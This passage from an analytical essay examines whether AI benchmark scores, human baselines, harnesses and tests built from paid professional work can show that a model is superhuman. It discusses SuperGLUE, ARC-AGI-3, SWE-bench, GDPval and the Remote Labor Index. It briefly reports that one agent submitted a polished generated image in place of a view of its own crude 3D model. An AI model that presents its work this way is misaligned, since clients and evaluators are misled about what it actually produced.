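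People in real offices can do better than this. They learn which jobs to hand over. OpenAI's agents, for instance, succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that serve its models. A failed attempt often contains something usable, and the person can do other work during the half-hour. Automatic tests may also replace most of the checking, as they can in METR's tasks. But the example assumes that an hour of checking catches every mistake, and a subtle error found a month later could cost more than the original job.

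### When speed is a sign of intelligence

A fast machine may have found a better method, or it may only be carrying out the ordinary one more quickly. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, illustrates the difference with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. How far does the fly go? One can add up its ever shorter trips as an infinite series, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered at once, and when someone assumed he knew the trick, he said he had summed the series. His answer and the time it took would not have shown which method he had used.

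Better methods can make long projects much faster. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes them twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. The factor grows with more layers of planning. A machine that finishes a complex project in a hundredth of the usual time might therefore have shown skill, whereas processing a million routine forms in a hundredth of the usual time would only show that it had plenty of computing power.

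Testers who can see an agent's work can count the steps it takes. METR says agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, since they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. It attributes part of the remaining difference to agents producing code faster. Only taking fewer actions could be a sign of greater skill, and even that may reflect how much the model has memorised.

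At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, or $5.75 million over 250 working days. If a laboratory that spends this much finishes sooner than its rivals, it may have a more intelligent machine, or it may be running many more copies of the same one.

Even when the machine's steps and running cost are secret, a tester can vary how much time people get. If experts given ten times as long produce equally good work, the machine's advantage on that task was speed, and it may be superhuman only in the sense of Bostrom's speed superintelligence. If the experts' results level off below the machine's however long they work, its advantage is quality. METR made a similar comparison in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When both had two hours, the best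 AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly overtook the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. Those agents are long obsolete, but they would have appeared superhuman in a test limited to two hours.

A speed test can also miss a superhuman machine, because many jobs are limited by something other than thinking speed. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a crane operator, who can't work faster than the crane. AI research is similarly limited by the time and hardware needed to train each model, and the essay leaves open whether a superintelligent researcher would speed it up by a factor of three or a thousand. If an experiment takes a person a month to plan and a year to run, a machine that produced the same plan in a minute would have the result only a month sooner, a speed-up of about 8%. If the machine's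 plan were so good that one experiment replaced ten, it would save years, but the tester would have to know that the other nine would otherwise have been needed.

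## Benchmark scores above the human baseline

Timing experts is slow and expensive, so most claims that an AI system is superhuman rest on a benchmark score that is higher than a human one. Someone collects a set of items, such as exam questions or programming problems, and writes an answer key. Software called a harness gives the items to the model and sends its answers to the scorer. A group of people attempts some or all of the same items, and their result becomes the human baseline. Any of these parts can put the model ahead even if the model itself stays the same. The wording of the items may give away the answers, the answer key may contain the same mistakes the model makes, the harness may give the model a better memory, or the people may have rushed through the work for low pay.

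### Who the humans were

An early example is SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks that researchers released in 2019. Microsoft's DeBERTa model soon averaged 90.3 on it, against 89.8 for the human baseline, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where such human figures came from. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

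The models answered every question in the test, but people usually answered a small sample. On BoolQ, a yes/no task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, and got 89.0% right. The best of the five leading models in 2023 got 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 100), or about 3 percentage points. The same people might easily have scored from 83% to 95% on a different 100 questions, so the model's lead could have come from the choice of questions.

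The way testers combine people's answers can matter even more. For most SuperGLUE tasks the human answer was the majority vote of several people, but for one task the baseline was the average of individual scores. Suppose five people each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A model that scored 88% would beat the average but not the majority vote, even though both come from the same answers. Real people tend to get the same confusing questions wrong, so voting would help them less than in this example.

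In SQuAD, a reading test, workers highlighted the part of a passage that answered a question. For the first version, the researchers calculated the human baseline by marking one worker's answer against the other workers' answers. Under exact scoring, a worker who understood the passage could therefore lose the mark by highlighting one word more than the others. The best systems beat this baseline by 8.3 points, and part of that lead probably reflects disagreement among workers about where a phrase ends.

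Declerck and colleagues also suspected that low pay had lowered the human scores. Workers on ReCoRD, another SuperGLUE task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and the best model beat them by almost five points. On MultiRC, where nobody reported the pay, the best model's lead was 7.8 points. MultiRC's answer key was also at fault. One question asks what causes a change in an object's motion, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Anyone who marks both true or both false gets one wrong.

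Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also none that people were still better. The specialised models they wrote about are long obsolete, but the faults they found were in how models were compared with people, and using a stronger model does not correct them.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues call for better human baselines in a 2025 workshop paper, *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*. Citing their work, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that human baselines are often unavailable, inconsistently measured or impossible to obtain in full. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources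 they could use, along with any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's theory of intelligence, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions they need. Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the best model scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

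With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes during the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

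| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the harness still makes a difference of 36 points. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter also made the runs faster and cheaper.

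Comparing results from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate one model's lead over another. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times as high, and the adapter can't explain the rise from 0.50% in six months.

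Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. For comparing models with people, there is a good argument for the adapter, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago and don't have to start each move from their notes. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools. The human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and its tools together.

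The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But a player who was always among the most efficient quarter would also beat the median on every level. The result shows that Astra is more efficient than the typical person who finishes a level, but not how it compares with the best players. Similarly, ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't show how many of them one person would solve.

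ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of what people do lacks.

### Faulty items and wrong keys

Models can also score well by using patterns in the items that people don't notice. Some language benchmarks give two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers found that models could do surprisingly well on several of these without seeing the first sentence. The crowdworkers who wrote the items had often produced contradictions by adding a negative word, so models could use a "not" in the second sentence to identify them. A model that relies on this habit would fail on sentences by writers who don't share it.

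Errors in the answer key limit what a score can show, even when the questions are sound. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and 15 of the keys are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly gets 485 marks, or 97%. A far weaker system may get the same score by knowing those 485 answers and nothing harder, since the test contains nothing harder. It may also have memorised the 15 wrong keys from its training data and missed 15 correctly keyed questions. Chance can easily add 1.5 points on a test of this length, so a system that gets 95.5% right in the long run may also score 97%.

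A person who knew every correct answer would score 97%, because the remaining answer keys are wrong. A score above that is a bad sign. A system that scores 99% has matched at least ten wrong keys, most likely because it was exposed to them or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, but it would still appear to outperform that person.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, had a similar problem with its answer key, which consists of automatic tests. A test may reject a correct program because, for instance, it expects a specific error message that the task description never mentioned. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems,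 had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution except the original one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the originals would score about 84%. The true ceiling is probably higher, because a faulty test may still accept some correct programs, but nobody knows by how much.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects every other one. Scores may therefore increasingly reflect memorization as they approach 100%. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

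FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, also had errors. In June 2026 Epoch published a version that addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems instead of 50. The errors may not all have affected the answers, but if one in ten had made the answer key wrong, about 4% of correct answers would have been marked wrong.

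When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the answer keys before the test, so wrong keys can't explain this result. Probably few mathematicians, if any, could solve all 43 problems alone. But someone already knew each answer, so a full score can't show that a system has gone beyond what mathematicians can do collectively. Sets of unsolved problems are meant to test that.

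### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. Their definition leaves out the human baseline, because several models may all be above it and still differ clearly from one another. They used leaderboard scores to calculate a saturation index for 60 text-based benchmarks:

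S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

Here s₁ is the score of the best model, s₅ is the score of the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. When chance could explain the gap between the two scores, R is small and S is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high.

Akhtar and colleagues' finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how they estimate the error. The usual formula divides by the number of items, *n*, but they divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 97% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth best scores 95%, their method gives a saturation index of 0.89, which is high, while the usual formula gives 0.07, which is low. When they tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3%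 stayed in the same one of five saturation classes, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than their count of saturated ones.

Age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because more items reduce the error, which lowers the index the formula produces. But a longer test can also detect smaller differences, which is a real advantage. Keeping the questions secret seemed to make no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to tell. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than those written by crowdworkers, but the crowdworkers'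 benchmarks were also older on average.

A saturated benchmark can still be a good one. If its items are sound and cover the whole skill, saturation means the models have mastered that skill, much as most adults have mastered the multiplication tables. The score can no longer show which of these models is better, but it can still show that a new one falls short.

### Why an exam says less about a machine

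Most benchmark makers give readers little help in judging whether a score reflects a real skill. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of most of these papers therefore could not tell whether a two-point lead was more than luck. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

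People also rely on exams that contain no real-world tasks. As Burden points out, universities use standardised tests because they expect the results to predict how well students will do later. An exam for doctors may not test whether a candidate can calm a frightened patient, notice that a chart belongs to someone else or learn from a mistake. It can omit these skills because nearly everyone who passes has learned them during years in hospitals. A language model can pass after training on textbooks and old exam papers, without any hospital experience. As with patents, testers have to check separately for the abilities that people who do well usually have.

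The questions also suit human test-takers. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that became a popular AI benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A student who does well can be expected to manage larger numbers with a little more time. *Measuring what Matters* warns against assuming the same of language models, which had trouble with larger numbers. Human exams also seldom ask the same question in several wordings, because a person who can answer one version can usually answer the others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' performance. Newer models may be more consistent, but checking this requires testing them on several wordings.

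Language models can substitute memory for skill to a degree that people can't. Declerck and colleagues describe a test of BART, an older language model, on factual questions. It got 76% right on questions it had seen in training, but less than 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. Examiners don't usually need to worry about this with students, because no student could memorise most of the possible questions.

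An AI that is skilled at each part of a job may still fail at the whole job. Buntz describes a trial in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to carry out research projects by themselves. The agents capably reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and their papers received verdicts of "reject" and "strong reject". Separate benchmarks for reading, coding and writing would not have revealed these weaknesses. Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are meant to avoid this problem by using paid professional work as the test items.

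### Do the scores share a common cause?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, whereas these faults should produce conflicting results. Psychologists find the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and many explain it by a general mental ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the audit of fifty-six benchmarks, offers some support for a similar general ability in AI models. It used results from 53 models and left out eight benchmarks with saturation or formatting problems. A single underlying ability predicted models' answers on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks about as well as a separate ability for each benchmark did. A high average over many benchmarks is better evidence than any single score because each test's particular faults partly cancel out.

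Benchmarks may agree for less interesting reasons, though, such as sharing an answer format. In the same study, a shared format was about twice as strongly linked to agreement as a shared subject (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Some benchmarks also agreed more closely with tests of other subjects than with tests of their own. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

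Agreement was also much weaker among safety benchmarks than among capability benchmarks. Tests meant to measure the same property, such as bias or how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Safety may cover several unrelated properties, in which case the tests could produce different rankings and still all be sound.

Model size is another possible common cause. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both grow with age, but someone who looked only at those two measurements might infer that a single ability explains both. Kearns argues that extracting a general factor from benchmark scores can lead to a similar mistake. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the factor is often a proxy for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Another method, called observational scaling laws, condenses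 benchmark scores into a few capability estimates and uses these, instead of size, to predict scores on other tasks. Kearns objects that the main estimate is still a proxy for size, and that the method ignores measurement error and so fits the quirks of particular benchmarks too closely.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI system's size influences a small number of capabilities, and these produce its benchmark scores, with some random error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model removed the dominant factor that had acted as a proxy for size, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This suggests that benchmarks contain information about distinct abilities that a plain average would not reveal.

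Strong agreement between benchmarks also cannot show that a model is superhuman. Even if fifty models ranked in the same order on every benchmark, we would still have to compare the top model with accountants to know whether it is better than a competent one.

### Extending the scale

A combined index can keep measuring after individual benchmarks have saturated. Such indices often use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

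p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the item. Suppose model X has an ability of 3.5 and model Y an ability of 4.5. On items of difficulty 0, X gets 97% right and Y gets 99%, a gap that a few wrong keys could hide. On items of difficulty 3.5, X gets 50% and Y gets 73%. If enough models have taken both tests, a statistician can work out how much harder the second one is and place all the results on one scale.

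Epoch's Capabilities Index applies this idea to many benchmarks. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Astra at 167. No single benchmark could have measured both models well, because GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough for Astra. But the index still needs some benchmarks that the best models have not saturated. If X and Y scored 97% or more on every available test, combining the tests would not help much. Placing people on the scale would also require testing them on the same benchmarks under comparable conditions, which brings back all the difficulties with human baselines.

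Another approach is to look at how models solve items that they all get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested this on past models. The researchers treated an item as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. An AI judge, given only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated items, compared them in pairs. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well each new model would do on harder items, which the judge never saw.

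The squared prediction error was 5.3 times lower than that of a simple rule that gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, so the typical prediction was off by about 2.3 times less. The rule is easy to beat, since any method that accounts for improvement should do better. Still, the judge saw only correct answers, so the transcripts contain information missing from the scores. Methods simpler than the judge, such as counting features of the text, didn't do significantly better than the rule.

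The evidence was strongest for coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, the judge's errors were also smaller than the rule's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the models' reasoning made predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science, which is a practical problem because companies often keep the reasoning of their best models secret. Even with the reasoning hidden, though, the judge beat the rule in coding on all six closed models in the study.

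The method was accurate for new models that were more capable than the earlier ones, as long as they worked in a similar way. It failed on the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems at length before answering. In mathematics the judge underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability, while its predictions for the other new models were close. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the squared error by only about half. A tester who relied on this method at the time would have missed a sharp rise in mathematical ability, and might again miss a sharp rise if the first superhuman system also worked in an unfamiliar way.

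## Tests built from paid professional work

A tester can give a machine work that people have already done for pay, instead of writing exam questions. The idea goes back to Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, who proposed an "employment test" in 2005, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints. A machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs it can do acceptably measures progress. His sample list includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these, and replied that human-level AI means being able to do such jobs.

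Nilsson meant his test to replace the Turing test. Cohen's *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005) reports critics' complaints that Turing's test is too oriented to language and not grounded in the physical world. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Nilsson cared whether a system could do useful and important things, not whether it could fool anyone. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks his test as more demanding than one that requires a robot to attend university and earn a degree.

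The fraction of jobs a system can do is an ambiguous measure, though. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, took his examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. A company could in principle reach 100% by writing a separate program for each job, without building anything generally intelligent. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that could learn any of the jobs, but the fraction doesn't distinguish such a system from a collection of separate programs. A superhuman mind could also fail because it lacks a body, since at least nine of the 22 jobs in his sample, including dishwasher, require physical work.

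Two current tests, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, follow Nilsson in using paid work. They use single pieces of work instead of whole jobs, and only work that people can do at a computer.

### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval, named after gross domestic product, in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These are the occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Their workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and journalists, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering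 drawing. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and reports its results on this public set.

An expert in the same occupation grades a model by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Although the deliverables were unlabelled, their style could hint at who had produced them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude models often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have used such clues to favour or penalise a model's work.

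Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest when the test launched, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5 reached 39.0% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Some of the differences were in presentation. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and Claude on layout, and telling GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors raised its win rate by 5 percentage points without adding to its knowledge of law or accountancy.

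Less than three months later, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reported a win rate of 70.9%, apparently for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Like the launch figure for Claude, this probably includes ties. If so, a model that equals a professional would score above 50%. For example, if graders call 30% of pairs ties and the model and the professional each win half of the rest, the model would score 65%.

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that ranks AI models, scores them on GDPval tasks with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. In June 2026 its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1769. On the usual Elo scale, a 121-point lead means Opus would win about two comparisons out of three. A later version, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Since the anchor is a model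 and not a person, a rating of 1890 doesn't show whether Opus is better than a professional, and it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 70.9%.

GDPval leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult. Each request contains all the context, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and where the data are. To test this, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, and GPT-5 did worse. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but including the time an expert needs to review the results and redo the failures reduced the overall speed-up to 1.12 times.

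### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) starts from finished projects instead of occupations. The team, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers, mostly to buy samples of work they had already done for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, the team had 240, which together were worth $143,991 and took more than 6,000 hours. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The set excludes work that requires a team or conversations with the client.

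Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different cut, with a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. An evaluator compares the AI's version with the professional's and chooses one of three ratings:

1. It does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
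2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the same standard and is better overall.

Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a rating of 2 or 3.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, but they were judging work of much more similar quality, where guessing would produce far less agreement.

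When Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026, the index listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, or about 38 projects, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Scale AI gives no confidence intervals. If the projects were a random sample of such work, 38 successes out of 240 would be consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 20%. Even the bottom of that range is more than four times Manus's rate at launch.

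Some of the improvement came from changes to the agents' set-up. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much stronger set-up for the three newest models, which had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. That budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore fairer than the one with Manus, though the difference in budget may account for some of Fable 5's lead.

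Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. It ranked the newer models correctly but scored them too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human evaluators. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect it. Today's agents are bad at that, so the AI judge tends to miss the same kinds of fault that the agents fail to correct.

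### Why the two results differ so much

GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 apparently scored 70.9% and 2.5%. The tests compare AI with professionals in similar ways but differ in several other respects.

| | GDPval, public set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 | 240 |
| Source | professionals in 44 occupations | mostly past freelance projects |
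| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Average time to judge one comparison | over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Success | graders rate it as good or better | as good or better, and acceptable to a client |

The longer projects on the Remote Labor Index can't explain most of the gap, although longer projects do give an agent more chances to fail. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 11% of the time. Win rates on GDPval did fall as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the newer models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and possibly slightly better. The Center for AI Safety concluded that METR's time horizons don't suit this kind of work, in which an agent may finish digital art that would take a person hours in minutes but be unable to transcribe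 a short piece of music.

Requiring work that a client would accept doesn't explain the gap between the two tests either. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 29% of these bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the experts preferred GPT-5's version. If GDPval had counted everything fit for use as a success, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 82% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71), and the gap would have been even wider.

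The two tests also use different tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering writing, web search and administration, which many professions share. That description omits GDPval's engineering drawings and video, but their own projects contain far more design and audiovisual work. Many failures on these projects came from agents that couldn't check their work. One delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and others drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts.

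Results within GDPval also vary by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on presentations. Plain text and presentations come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause. Even so, a test-maker could change the headline result considerably by including more of one format. Neither 70.9% nor 15.8% estimates how much of all professional work AI can do.

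### Do these tests measure something new?

If tests of paid work capture an ability that exams miss, some models should do unusually well on them compared with their exam results. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for this pattern in Artificial Analysis's scores for 421 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, were economic, meaning that their makers intended them to stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

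Zhu first used factor analysis to look for underlying abilities, or factors, that several benchmarks share. One factor dominated, and it closely followed the models' release dates. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the rule chosen in advance still gave only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. They did group together when Zhu set the number of factors to three, but no criterion justified that number.

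The second test was to hide one economic benchmark at a time and predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation, and three factors explained 80.8%. This gain was too consistent to be chance under the linear methods, which predicted best, but under decision-tree methods the simple average did better. The gain was also slightly larger for the eight academic benchmarks than for the economic ones. The scores therefore contain some information that a single average loses, but it isn't specific to paid work. Because the other three economic benchmarks helped with each prediction, this test couldn't show whether the economic group as a whole adds anything.

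So there is little evidence that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. The study was small and could have missed one, and it didn't include the Remote Labor Index, whose design and video projects are less like an exam. But a buyer can mostly predict a model's rank on GDPval from its average score.

However, models can improve without changing rank. If every model kept its rank but became ten times as likely to satisfy a client, the automation rate would rise from 1.5% to 15%, while Zhu's correlations could stay the same. These tests mainly add a better human baseline, because they use a professional's finished work instead of a crowdworker's quick answer. Artificial Analysis removes that advantage by rating the models only against one another. Whether high scores lead to revenue or lost jobs depends on how firms use the systems, which neither test records.

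### What a perfect score would mean

A model that scored 100% on either test would have produced work at least as good as one professional's on every task. That would be a great achievement, but companies hope for the same from a good new employee. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model with a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index might still be worse than people at some remote jobs, because the test leaves out some kinds of work. Even if the test covered every job, a perfect score could not distinguish a system slightly better than the professionals from one better than all of them together.

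The ceiling exists partly because some work leaves no room to improve on a competent professional's result. A good accountant and a superintelligence reconciling the same ledger should produce the same figures. Measuring success in money doesn't remove this ceiling in the Remote Labor Index, which values each project at what the freelancer charged. An AI that designed the finest ring ever made would earn the same amount as one that merely satisfied the client.

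Disagreement among graders can lower the ceiling further. If a grader picks the worse of two deliverables one time in ten, a system that is always better than the professional would score 90%, and one that is better 95% of the time would score 86%. On 220 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Extending the scale past one professional

Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval has no "upper limit", because OpenAI could compare new models with ever stronger models instead of with professionals. The Remote Labor Index already has a similar open-ended measure. Alongside the automation rate, it reports Elo ratings that fix the human baseline at 1,000 and allow models to score higher. The best agent at launch was rated 509. A model that beat the professionals three times out of four would be rated about 1,190, and a successor that beat that model equally often would be rated about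 1,380.

Such a scale could continue indefinitely, but the higher ratings would depend on a chain of comparisons between models. They would show that graders preferred each model's work to the previous model's, which might reflect better engineering or only more attractive slides. Nobody would know how many professionals, or how much time, it would take to match a rating of 3,000.

A stronger human baseline would keep that connection. The tester could give each brief to *n* randomly chosen professionals and compare the AI only with the best result. If *p* is the share of professionals who do better work than the AI, the AI's chance of winning is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

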